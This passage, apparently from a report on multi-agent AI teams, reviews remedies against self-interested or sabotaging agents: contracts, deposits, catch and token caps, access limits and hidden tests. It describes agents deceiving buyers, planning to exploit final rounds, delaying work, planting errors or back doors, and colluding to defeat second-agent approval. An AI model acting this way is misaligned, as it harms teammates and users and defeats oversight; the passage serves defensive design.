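| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Contracts were also the best remedy for free-riding in the public-goods game. They achieved 88% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 47% for mediation, 33% for repetition and at most 17% for reputation.

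The scores are payoffs, so a high score doesn't always mean that a model cooperated. The two Gemini versions scored above 1 with contracts because they received payments from other players. Claude sometimes accepted bad terms. In the public-goods game with contracts, it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1.00 it would have earned if everyone had free-ridden. An agent that writes contracts well can therefore use them to exploit its teammates within the rules. Mediation failed mostly with GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often didn't delegate even when delegating was in their interest.

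Reputation did much worse here than in Ren and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that RepuNet's agents could drop a bad partner, while these agents had to play whomever they were assigned. Half of RepuNet's agents were also altruistic from the start. The extra records in the extended version didn't help, and agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

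Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. The average score then rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation and contracts, but they could not run this simulation for reputation. The result is encouraging for teams of self-interested agents, but none of the agents was trying to make the group fail. A saboteur may accept a lower payoff, and colluders could use the same mechanisms to keep their own agreements.

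### Deposits that a dishonest agent loses

A deposit can deter dishonesty even if the agent has no future with the team. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested this in a market where GPT-4o agents bought and sold products whose quality only the seller knew. An honest seller earned $4 on a high-quality product, while one that passed off a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6. Sellers could back their claims with an $8 deposit, which went to the buyer if a $1 challenge proved the claim false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *c*, lying is less profitable than honesty when

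6 − 8*c* < 4,

or when *c* exceeds 25%.

With reputation alone, about 46 sales per run were fraudulent. With deposits as well, the number fell to 14, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. Both buyers and sellers earned more. The researchers probed the sellers' intentions in the market without deposits and found that every seller planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating no longer matters.

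Deposits helped less during a simulated price war, with an average of 8.0 fraudulent sales compared with 9.8 under reputation alone. Each of these averages comes from five runs, and the results varied widely.

An agent team could use computing budget or access to future tasks as the deposit. This would discourage a self-interested agent from making false claims or breaking promises, if someone can check those claims and promises afterwards with little effort. It would not deter a saboteur that is willing to lose the deposit, and an honest agent would lose its deposit if a check wrongly found it at fault.

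### Limits that the agents cannot override

The remedies so far rely on agents responding to incentives. An enforced limit also works against those that don't. In the fishing game, software could cap each agent's catch at

*h*/(2*n*)

tons, where *h* is the current stock and *n* the number of agents. The total catch then can't exceed half the stock, so the lake never shrinks. With four agents and a full lake, Luke could take only 12.5 tons instead of 25. If the others caught 10 tons each, 57.5 tons would remain, enough to refill the lake. Luke would still break its promise, but nobody would have to detect this to save the fish.

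The cap requires a known growth rate and reliable identities, since an agent that could register under three names would get three quotas. Luke can also keep taking more than its teammates while staying within its quota, so the cap prevents collapse but doesn't make the shares fair.

Limits on tokens or time work similarly against delay. In Xie and colleagues' decentralised teams, a cap of 8,000 tokens per multiple-choice question would hold the overhead from a delaying saboteur to 23%, compared with 68% without a cap. The cap should apply to each agent separately, because a saboteur could use up a shared budget before its teammates had finished. The developer also has to measure how often honest agents would exceed it, because too low a cap would cut off careful work on hard questions.

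Restricting each agent's access limits the damage a compromised agent can do. An agent can't leak a password it never receives, and a reviewer without permission to edit files can't plant an error in them. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, the system can require approval from a second agent. This stops a lone saboteur if the second agent checks carefully, but it doesn't stop two agents that collude. These restrictions also don't prevent an agent from giving false advice during its normal work.

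### Testing the work instead of the worker

An independent test can catch false advice once it reaches the finished product. Take the voting team with an undetected saboteur, which is right 81.9% of the time, and suppose a test rejects 90% of wrong answers and no right ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

0.819/(0.819 + 0.181 × 0.1) ≈ 97.8%.

This is better than the 94.2% of a clean team without a test, and the developer doesn't have to know whether the errors came from a saboteur or a weak model. But the test rejects about 16% of the answers, which the team then has to redo. If the saboteur is still there, the next attempt may fail too, so repeated failures are a good reason to replace agents.

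The calculation assumes that the saboteur can't deliberately make errors that the test misses, such as logic errors that get past a compiler. The developer should therefore hide some tests from the agents and store them where no agent can edit them. Even hidden tests cover only what their author thought to check, so a program can pass all of them and still contain a back door.

Tests are much harder to write for a research report or a business plan than for a program. They also fail to detect behaviour that leaves the product intact. A program can pass every test even if it was finished late or a single agent wrote it while its teammates did nothing. A developer who cares about cost as well as quality also has to set a budget for each agent and record what each one delivered.
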